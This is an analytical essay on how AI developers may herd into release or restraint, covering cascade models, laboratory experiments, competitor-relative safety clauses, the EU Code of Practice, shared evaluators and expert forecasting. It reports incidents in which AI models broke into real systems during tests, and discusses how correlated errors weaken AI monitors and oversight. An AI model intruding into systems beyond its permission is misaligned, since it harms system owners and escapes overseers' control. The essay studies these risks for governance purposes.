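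The 92.7% and 70% are all-things-considered estimates, so readers can recover the third developer's signal only if they know exactly what it had already seen. Many will get this wrong. The survey describes models in which people treat each earlier opinion as independent, although it partly repeats the ones before it. They count the first few signals repeatedly and can become almost certain of something false, even if everybody shares exact beliefs. If the third developer published its own estimate, 70% or 30%, readers could see its signal directly. A bare verdict such as "acceptable risk" wouldn't reveal the signal, because the developer would give the same verdict whichever signal it had received.

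Estimates also have to stay visible to everyone who decides later. In one extension of the model, each person learns the signal of the person just before them, as when a colleague explains a decision. Wrong cascades still form, and some never end. Another remedy is to have early deciders choose without seeing one another's choices. If 15 developers do this, a sixteenth can infer all 15 signals, but none of the 15 can learn from the others, and each is wrong 30% of the time.

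None of these remedies gives developers a reason to collect evidence. Suppose testing takes even a little time or money, and the first developer has tested its system and released it. If the second developer's tests also supported release, it would release. If they supported holding back, the evidence would be evenly balanced, and releasing would be no worse than holding back. Testing therefore can't improve the second developer's decision, so it skips the tests. Every later developer reasons the same way. The group then relies on one signal and is wrong 30% of the time, and publishing estimates would not help, because only one developer has any evidence to publish.

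### Herding into release and herding into restraint

The model makes no distinction between release and restraint, but in a unilateralist situation one release is enough to affect everyone. The 1992 paper gives a close parallel from academic publishing. A referee who learns that two other journals have turned a paper down becomes more likely to reject it. Acceptance by any journal ends the process, so only rejections can cascade. Similarly, patients on transplant waiting lists refuse good kidneys because earlier patients refused them.

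A cascade of restraint limits the unilateralist's curse. If a system is harmful, the first two developers both hold back 49% of the time, and then nobody ever releases it. The chance that somebody releases it is therefore 51%, however many developers there are. If they ignored one another and followed their own signals, that chance would be 83.2% with five developers and 99.5% with 15. But two false alarms at the start would also keep a beneficial system from the world 9% of the time, compared with 0.24% for five developers who ignored one another. Anyone who considers a harmful release much worse than a lost benefit should prefer this kind of herding to none.

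Restraint is hard to correct because it produces hardly any evidence about what a release would have done. When a system is released, people use it and find its faults, and this evidence can end a mistaken cascade. The survey illustrates the problem with two options, one of which pays either 1 or −1 and the other either 2 or −2. Once people find that the first pays 1, they may stay with it forever and never learn that the second would have paid 2.

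How much developers learn from a release depends on the kind of harm. Herding into release tends to correct itself when the faults are ordinary, but developers may learn little about rare disasters even from long experience. Suppose a released system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After a year without one, the probability that the system is the dangerous kind has fallen only from 50% to 47%. After five years it is still 37%, and only a catastrophe would settle which kind it is.

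#### When nobody sees the refusals

Restraint is also often invisible. Doctors may know how many colleagues have prescribed a new drug, but not how many considered and decided against it. Similarly, a developer that shelves a system doesn't have to tell anyone. When Anthropic announced that it was holding back Claude Mythos Preview, it gave its rivals information they would normally lack.

In theory, cascades of restraint should not occur when refusals are invisible. Guarino, Harmgart and Huck showed this in 2011 for people who see how many others have acted but do not know how many have had the chance. If everybody who saw no action stayed out whatever their signal, nobody would ever act. People could then learn nothing from the absence of action, so anyone with a favourable signal would do better to follow it, and the cascade could not last.

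People behaved differently in an experiment by Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, reported in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*. The researchers recruited 195 people, mostly students, at University College London and put them in groups of three, ten or 19. A computer determined whether a project was good or bad, and each person received a signal about it that was right 70% of the time. Participants decided whether to invest, knowing how many people before them had invested but not their own place in the queue. Before seeing their signals, they stated what they would do for each signal and each possible number of earlier investments, so the researchers could see directly who would ignore the signal. Participants earned £7 for a correct decision in each of three randomly chosen rounds.

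A person with a favourable signal should always have invested when nobody else had. In that situation, participants chose to invest 71% of the time in groups of three, but only 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of 19. They stayed out whatever their signal in 51% of cases in groups of ten and 54% in groups of 19, although theory predicts this should never happen.

People in the larger groups lost almost nothing by making this mistake. If others behave as the theory predicts, a person in a group of ten who has a favourable signal and sees no investments faces odds of only 1.03 to 1 that the project is good. In a group of 19, the odds are almost exactly even. The same formula gives about 1.2 to 1 for five developers, or a 55% chance that the system is beneficial. A developer gives up little by staying out in such cases, and one that cared more about harm than about lost benefits would be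 right to do so. But the reluctance affected the whole group. People in the larger groups should have invested almost 60% of the time, but they did so no more than 40% of the time.

AI developers also know more than these participants did. A company has some idea which rivals could have released a similar system by now, and if none has, it can reasonably infer that some of them decided against it. The survey shows that when people know roughly their place in the queue, rational cascades of restraint become possible again, even though nobody sees others refuse.

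Developers can also wait, unlike the people in the basic model. In one model from the survey, everyone delays until the best-informed person acts, and then all the others follow at once. A sudden burst of releases could therefore rest on one developer's evidence. In other models, people treat a long wait as bad news, because anyone with favourable evidence would probably have acted by now, and investment stops.

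### Deferring without seeing anyone's choice

Developers can hide what they know even if they decide simultaneously, without seeing one another's choices. Petersen shows this in *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* by applying Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 jury model to the unilateralist's curse. In this model, each developer cares about what happens to the world, whoever causes it. As in the meta-rationality model, it should therefore ask what would follow if its choice were decisive, that is, if every other developer had held back.

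Suppose 15 developers have signals that are right 75% of the time, and each wants a release if it is more likely than not to be beneficial. If each follows its own signal, a developer with a favourable signal is decisive only when the other 14 signals are all unfavourable. One of these cancels its own, and the remaining 13 make the odds about 1.6 million to one that the system is harmful, so it should hold back. But if every developer reasons this way and never releases, a developer with a favourable signal can learn nothing about the others' signals from their restraint, and should release after all.

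The way out is for developers with favourable signals to release only some of the time. Let p be the accuracy of the signals and σ the chance that a developer with a favourable signal releases. Those with unfavourable signals always hold back. If the system is beneficial, each developer releases with probability pσ, so the other 14 all hold back with probability (1 − pσ)^14. If it is harmful, they do so with probability (1 − (1 − p)σ)^14. A developer will leave its choice to chance only if both options look equally good, which requires the system to be equally likely to be beneficial or harmful when its choice is decisive:

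p(1 − pσ)^14 = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)σ)^14

With p = 0.75, rearranging and taking the fourteenth root gives

(1 − 0.25σ) / (1 − 0.75σ) = 3^(1/14) = 1.082

and so σ = 0.145. A developer whose tests favour release therefore acts on them only about 15% of the time.

If the system is harmful, each developer releases it with probability 0.25 × 0.145, or 3.6%, and there is a 43% chance that at least one of the 15 releases it. If it is beneficial, each developer releases it with probability 10.9%, and there is an 18% chance that nobody does. The table compares these results with the other ways the same 15 developers could decide. The figures for developers who decide in turn use the cascade model's assumption that each wants only its own choice to be right.

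| How the 15 developers decide | Chance that a harmful system comes out | Chance that a beneficial system does not |
|---|---|---|
| Each goes by its own signal | 98.7% | almost zero |
| Each asks what follows if its choice is decisive | 43% | 18% |
| Each decides in turn after seeing earlier choices | 44% | 6% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Rational deference thus removes more than half of the risk of a harmful release, but it is a poor substitute for a vote. It also does not improve as the group grows. The two errors are 43% and 14% with five developers, and 42% and 19% with an unlimited number. Raising the required chance of benefit from 50% to 60% would lower the first error for 15 developers to 30% but raise the second to 33%. A vote does better because it uses every signal. When the system is beneficial, about 11 of the 15 developers have favourable evidence on average, but fewer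 than two act on it. The rest of the 11 look the same as developers whose tests found a danger.

AI companies are unlikely to decide a release by lottery, but real evidence comes in degrees, so a developer can get a similar effect by acting only on its most favourable results. The release thresholds that Bostrom and colleagues calculated work this way. Petersen also points out that the game has several equilibria. In one, a single developer follows its own signal and the others never release, so both error rates are 25%. The developers would have to agree in advance on which one that is, and if they can do that, they can probably also arrange a vote.

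There is some evidence that people do reason about when their choices matter. Petersen cites a 2000 study by Guarnaschelli and colleagues in which individual jurors behaved as the strategic theory of unanimous verdicts predicts, though the theory predicted the juries' decisions less well. A 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues found that firms in federal auctions were very good at allowing for the winner's curse.

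### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) ran the first experimental test of the cascade model. In each round, they used one of two urns without telling participants which. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn, heard all the earlier guesses, and then publicly guessed which urn it was. The researchers paid for correct guesses. When early guesses gave later participants reason to ignore their own draws, cascades formed in most rounds. Cavatorta and colleagues report that in similar experiments with 10 to 20 people, participants who should follow others against their own private information typically do so in 65% to 75% of cases.

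The results depend on what people are paid for. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment under three reward schemes. When they paid each person for being right, they found cascades, as Anderson and Holt had. The second scheme rewarded everyone if the majority was right. This gives early participants a reason to reveal their own signals, because a vote that copies earlier ones adds no information. The third rewarded people for conforming and produced substantial cascades. AI developers may also be rewarded for conforming, if a mistake damages a company's reputation less when its rivals made it too.

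#### Do people follow too much or too little?

Most of the evidence suggests that people follow too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 cascade experiments and calculated how often each choice paid off. A rational participant should abandon their own signal once it is more likely wrong than right, but the average participant did so only when the odds against it were more than 2 to 1. When following others would have paid better, most participants stuck with their own signal, and they earned only 53% of what was available, little more than they could have earned by guessing.

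These figures probably exaggerate the bias. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, but participants knew the true accuracy. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, used the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%, and earned 87% of what was available. When people should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time. The average participant went against their own signal once the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same researchers found almost no bias.

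Even the larger bias would not prevent a cascade among developers whose signals are right 70% of the time. After two releases, a third developer with an unfavourable signal faces odds of 2.3 to 1 that its signal is wrong, which is just above Weizsäcker's threshold. But people do not all switch at the same point, and this variation matters more than the average switching point. Suppose developers with contrary evidence follow the others only 60% of the time, and everyone knows this. During a run of releases, the next developer will then release a beneficial system 88% of the time and a harmful one 72% of the time. About four of these releases together are as informative as one independent signal, and a single refusal is as informative as a full signal. Learning therefore slows but does not stop, and a long wrong cascade is less likely than the basic model implies.

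This makes it less worrying that developers might copy one another's releases purely because they take them as evidence. Restraint is different, because participants who saw no investments in the experiment by Cavatorta and colleagues gave their own signals too little weight, the opposite of the usual finding. A developer with favourable evidence might likewise read too much into its rivals' restraint and hold back too, so nobody else would learn of its evidence.

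Most of these laboratory experiments also made independent judgment easier, because participants received their signal for free and knew exactly how accurate it was. A developer has to pay for its tests, may be unsure how far to trust them, and has less reason to run them if it expects to follow other developers anyway.

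## Whether AI developers already follow one another

People in the cascade model follow others because they treat earlier choices as evidence. AI companies also make similar choices in quick succession, but they may do so for other reasons. A company may match a rival to avoid losing customers, whatever it thinks of the rival's judgment. Or both companies may have reached the same view from the same evidence. When members of a group behave alike, their behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether they influence one another. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this general difficulty the reflection problem.

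The remedy depends on why developers act alike. If they defer to each other's judgment, having them record their estimates before seeing anyone else's would recover the independent judgments that deference hides. That would do little for a developer that already knows the risk but feels unable to act on it. If developers agree because they all ran the same test, they need a different test. The table lists some observations that would help distinguish these cases.

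| What to look for | Deferring to a rival's judgment | Matching a rival under pressure | Reaching the same view from common evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's all-things-considered estimate | Changes when it learns what the rival chose | Stays the same | Changes when the evidence appears, whether or not a rival has acted |
| Which rivals it resembles most | Those with the best evidence | Those that threaten its sales | Those that saw the same evidence |
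| Its response on learning that the rival ran no tests | Goes back to its own estimate | Keeps matching | Keeps its view |
| Its response to a rival's restraint | Follows it as readily as a release | Seldom follows it | Holds back only if the evidence supports that |

The most useful record would be two estimates by the developer, one written before it learned of its rival's choice and one written after. Da and Huang could study forecasters in roughly this way because the website logged who had looked at other people's forecasts. AI companies do not publish anything comparable, so outsiders must rely on weaker clues, such as timing and stated reasons.

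In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold. This looks much more like a response to its own evidence than like imitation of Anthropic, which had held back Claude Mythos Preview four months earlier, also because of worries about hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that a different model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI then reviewed its paused work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

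After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, OpenAI influenced a rival in a way that added information instead of suppressing it.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

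The clearest written evidence that AI developers follow one another is in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

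Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total risk it poses. A very dangerous system can have a low marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already available. Companies often have good reason to measure marginal risk, which is easier to estimate than absolute risk, and other industries also measure it. But those industries rarely use a competitor as the baseline. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

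Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it adopted a much broader clause, which was still in force when GovAI published its study. The clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own system would add little risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

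OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it that month. The clause applied if another developer released a system with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

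Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that it could lower the security around a model if the model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also noted that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

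Meta's framework went further by making the comparison part of its definition of danger. A model met Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies each released a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would meet the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues give a similar example from liability law, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the operators liable.

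#### What kind of following this is

These six companies adopted their clauses within about six months of one another, starting with Anthropic. A shared deadline explains much of this timing, which might otherwise suggest a cascade. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that February. The deadline does not explain why they all included clauses about competitors. Some may have borrowed the idea from Anthropic, but competing companies could also have arrived at it separately.

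The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses let a company relax its own safeguards when a rival has done something dangerous, because its restraint would no longer achieve much. In the table's terms this is matching rather than deference in belief, since the company need not change its estimate of the danger. A company that deferred to its rival's judgment would take the rival's release as a sign that the system was safe. Competition is a likely motive for matching, though Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks mentions it explicitly.

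If a company judges its model acceptable because similar models are already available, readers learn little about how dangerous the company thinks the model is. If five companies did this, they would not be making five independent judgments of absolute risk, because each judgment would depend on what the other four had released.

#### What a company would have to know

To use such a clause properly, a company has to judge that a rival's model has dangerous capabilities, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could easily get each of these judgments wrong.

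Companies find it hard to judge even their own models' capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company has less access to a rival's model, and the rival's public claims may be incomplete or exaggerated. But rivals can learn a fair amount about each other's models if they cooperate. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025 and published the results, as VentureBeat reported.

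Safeguards are harder to observe than capabilities. A company may keep some secret for security reasons, and a model's answers do not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two developers may also use different methods that work equally well. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they probably cannot rank a rival's reliably.

Whether total risk would stay the same depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, a second unguarded model adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first one, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, risk grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company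 adds to it. The argument that total risk would stay the same is weakest for loss of control. If one system has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such system roughly doubles the chance that at least one escapes, and the two might also interact.

The more rivals a developer has, the more likely it is to find a false reason to relax its safeguards. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards, and that one such conclusion is reason enough to relax its own. If a developer's mistakes about its four rivals are independent, the chance that it makes at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. As in the unilateralist's curse, the most extreme of several estimates decides the outcome. Competitive pressure would also push every developer's mistakes in the same direction, because each saves money if it concludes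 that its rivals are less careful.

#### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could decline even if companies made these judgments perfectly. One is a race to the bottom, in which a single company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly do the same to stay competitive, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this decline but does not prevent it. If every developer except the least careful one made the same promise and knew the others' safeguards exactly, their safeguards could still fall to just above the least careful developer's level. They could fall further if a developer underestimated a rival's safeguards and set its own below them, which might give the rival a reason to lower its own.

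The other path is gradual, and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog in slowly heating water. Each company makes a change that adds a little to the total risk and looks reasonable by itself. A company may consider a 5% increase too small to matter, but ten such increases across the industry compound to 63%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or copying anyone's opinion. It can continue because each company measures its change against the current level of risk, and no one is responsible for the total.

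A fixed baseline would prevent some of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, places a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Competitors' new releases do not change that baseline. The framework's rules for accepting risk also make no exception for competitors' behaviour. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

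That document did not replace the older policy, though. OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause on competitors, was still the foundation of its approach. In August it announced that it would revise the framework, without saying whether the clause would stay. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical cyber capabilities. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should need before continuing certain kinds of training.

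Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision made its policy less dependent on competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The companies have therefore not all moved in the same direction since adopting these clauses, which would be surprising if they were simply copying one another.

### When one assessment stands in for another

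European rules come closer to letting developers rely on an earlier judgment. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can skip part of the work for a new model if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

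A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has its report.
- The developer using it as a reference has sufficient visibility into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
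- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it also meets these conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
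- There are no known differences in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it is higher.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover missing information and measurement errors, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, give them the usual access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip updating the report every six months.

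Developers will mostly use this provision within their own model families. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of Anthropic training its large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. This is a sensible way to save effort because the smaller models are less capable.

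A rival's model is much harder to use as a reference. The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters (the numbers that encode what a model has learned). Competitors hardly ever share that much, so although one developer's assessment could in principle stand in for another's, this should be rare.

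Even within one company, a mistake about the reference model carries over to every model that relies on it. The provision for older models adds to this risk, because a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference model without having gone through the Code's full assessment. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has up to six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

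A separate exemption depends more directly on other developers. A model needs none of the Code's protections against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is fairly strong, since thieves gain little by stealing a worse model than they could download for free. But this exemption has no visibility condition, and one company can remove the security requirement for every weaker model in the industry by publishing a powerful one.

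The Code also encourages convergence in less obvious ways. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as best. Developers must also estimate when their models will reach new levels of risk, and they may take into account forecasts made jointly with other developers. The Code does not require them to record their own estimates first.

### Common sources of error

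Developers can make the same mistake without following one another. If they share a framework, evaluators or tools, a flaw in one of these affects every developer's judgment.

AI developers' safety frameworks have a common origin. OpenAI acknowledges in its Frontier Governance Framework that it drew on the idea of responsible scaling policies, first proposed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under such a policy, a developer defines dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. If a serious danger does not show up as a measurable capability, every framework built on this pattern could miss it. Laws now reinforce the pattern. In its blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI points out that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have requirements in common, so companies would produce similar documents even if they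 never read one another's.

But the frameworks still differ on important details. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* compares the points at which OpenAI and Anthropic consider it dangerous for AI to speed up its own development. OpenAI's critical threshold requires progress to become five times as fast for several months, while Anthropic used a factor of two. A development that doubled the speed of progress would therefore have met Anthropic's factor but not OpenAI's. Such differences make it less likely that both companies overlook the same danger.

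#### Evaluators and staff

A small group of organisations does much of the outside testing. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers. In November 2026 it invited METR and Apollo Research, along with Transluce and Goodfire, to work inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR also tests other companies' models. All the companies that took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

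If METR's methods have a blind spot, several companies' assessments could contain the same error. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to be independent of the developer they assess, but it does not require different developers to use different evaluators. If developers share an evaluator, adding more companies would do little to correct its mistakes, as in the earlier example of five developers who rely on one public test.

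A shared evaluator also has advantages that the correlation formula leaves out. It can compare companies on the same scale and notice outliers. METR's public report includes information about unreleased models that competitors could not have obtained otherwise, although each participant decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose. Without a shared evaluator, a company may have no external evaluator. The forum post on self-improvement criticizes OpenAI because this was the only category in its report on GPT-5.5 without one. Other companies would be less likely to repeat OpenAI's mistakes in that category, but those mistakes would also be less likely to be discovered.

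The evaluators do not all use the same methods, so their errors probably overlap less than if they all ran one benchmark. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, this testing covered areas from deception to laboratory planning and included METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

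People carry ideas between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2024. Such moves spread assumptions about which dangers matter and how to test for them. They can also spread knowledge that a company would otherwise keep to itself, so it is unclear whether they improve or worsen the industry's judgment.

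#### AI models as assessors

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models. OpenAI introduced a monitoring system in August 2026 that uses detectors to find signs of trouble inside a model as it works. When they find any, automated investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning, and the system alerts human staff if it identifies a likely serious violation. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

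These checks are less independent than they appear if the models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so using a competitor's model does not guarantee a company an independent opinion.

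Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, with models' mistakes becoming more alike as the models became more capable. When they used models to grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. An AI assessor might therefore approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

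Correlated errors can make a second AI monitor much less useful. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both miss it 5.5% of the time, so the second monitor removes a little under half of the misses instead of nine tenths. The 60% figure cannot be used as this correlation because it measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Both studies also tested models that are well over a year old. Their results don't show how much errors overlap between the monitors that developers actually use, but they are a good reason to measure it.

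### Whether discussion makes experts agree

If people who study AI risk readily deferred to one another, their estimates should move closer together after they talk. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this fairly directly. In it, 169 people forecast the chances of various catastrophes. They included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months, and could earn money for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

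*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged over months of argument. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller project that gave people with opposing views even more opportunity to persuade one another. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so some persistence was to be expected, but the changes were still strikingly small.

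Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed several hundred experts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The early results also showed wide disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave broadly similar answers as groups, so most of the disagreement was within professions. The panel does not test persuasion as the tournament did, but it shows that experts with similar training and access to the same public evidence can reach very different conclusions.

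This is substantial evidence against herding in belief. It is consistent with most of the cascade experiments, in which people gave others' choices too little weight. Because the forecasters kept their own views, an outsider could still see how much they disagreed and pool their estimates.

The evidence applies less well to AI companies. Most of these forecasters did not work for competing developers, and they lost no sales by disagreeing. Many already had firm opinions about AI and knew the main arguments. They were also stating beliefs rather than deciding whether to release a product. A company could hold its opinions just as firmly and still match a rival's safeguards, as the clauses on competitors would allow.

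Forecasters who disagree can also make the same mistake. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed persistently about extinction, but both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have corrected the mistake.

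## Deferring in action while reporting one's own estimate

Experts who keep disagreeing still give an outsider several opinions to pool. AI developers could preserve that advantage deliberately, by agreeing to act together while they go on judging for themselves. Under this separation, a developer defers in action but still forms its own estimate and reports it honestly. For a release decision, the procedure has four steps:

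1. Each developer estimates the risk from its own evidence, before adjusting for what the others think.
2. It reports that estimate to the others, or to a body they all trust.
3. The developers or that body pool the reports by a rule that everyone accepted in advance.
4. Every developer acts on the result, whatever its own estimate was.

The idea of deferring only in action comes from the moral deference model of Bostrom and colleagues, in which developers follow a group rule without having to adopt the group's opinion. The model doesn't strictly require them to report their own estimates. If the rule is that the tallest of five developers decides for everyone, the other four can keep their independent opinions, but those opinions never affect the decision, so the group does no better than if the four had copied the tallest. Independent judgment therefore helps the group only if the rule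 pools the developers' estimates.

Reporting would also help developers that decide by imagining how a vote among them would go. Bostrom and colleagues admit that people may overestimate how widely others share their views, and developers that had seen one another's reports would not have to guess what the others think.

A developer might also want its estimate to count but be unwilling to abide by the result. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of five nations that could each alter the climate. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by it, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless. They suggest that it may be fair to exclude the fifth nation, and that the threat of exclusion may encourage others to comply. However, the group then decides without the fifth nation's evidence.

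### Five estimates and one limit

Suppose five developers put the chance that a new system would cause a catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 20%. They have agreed to allow its release only if the pooled estimate is 3% or lower. The table shows whether release would be allowed under different rules, both with these estimates and after the developers have moved theirs towards a published estimate of 2%.

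| Pooling rule | Own estimates | After moving halfway to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1%: release | 1.4%: release |
| Median | 2%: release | 2%: release |
| Geometric mean | 3.3%: withhold | 2.6%: release |
| Mean | 6%: withhold | 2.98%: release |
| Highest estimate | 20%: withhold | 6.3%: withhold |

When developers act alone, the outcome depends on the lowest estimate, because the most optimistic developer can release the system by itself. A majority vote gives the same answer as the median, because three of the five estimates are below the limit.

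If one of the five estimates is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one, the chance of a catastrophe is their mean, 6%, which is a good argument for using the mean. The median makes more sense if extreme estimates are usually mistakes, because it stays at 2% whether the most worried developer reports 6% or 90%. Under the mean, that developer could stop the release by reporting anything above 5%. Because the rule determines how much power one worried developer has, the group should choose it before anyone knows which developer that will be.

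The last column shows what happens if one of the developers at 2% publishes its estimate first and the others move halfway towards it before they report. Halfway is measured in ratios, which suits estimates that differ by large factors, so the 20% estimate goes from ten times the published figure to about 3.2 times, or 6.3%. The mean falls just below the limit and the release goes ahead, although nobody has learned anything new about the system. The disagreement also looks much smaller, with the highest estimate now about 4.5 times the lowest instead of 20 times. The median doesn't change, but only because it doesn't depend on how high the highest estimate is.

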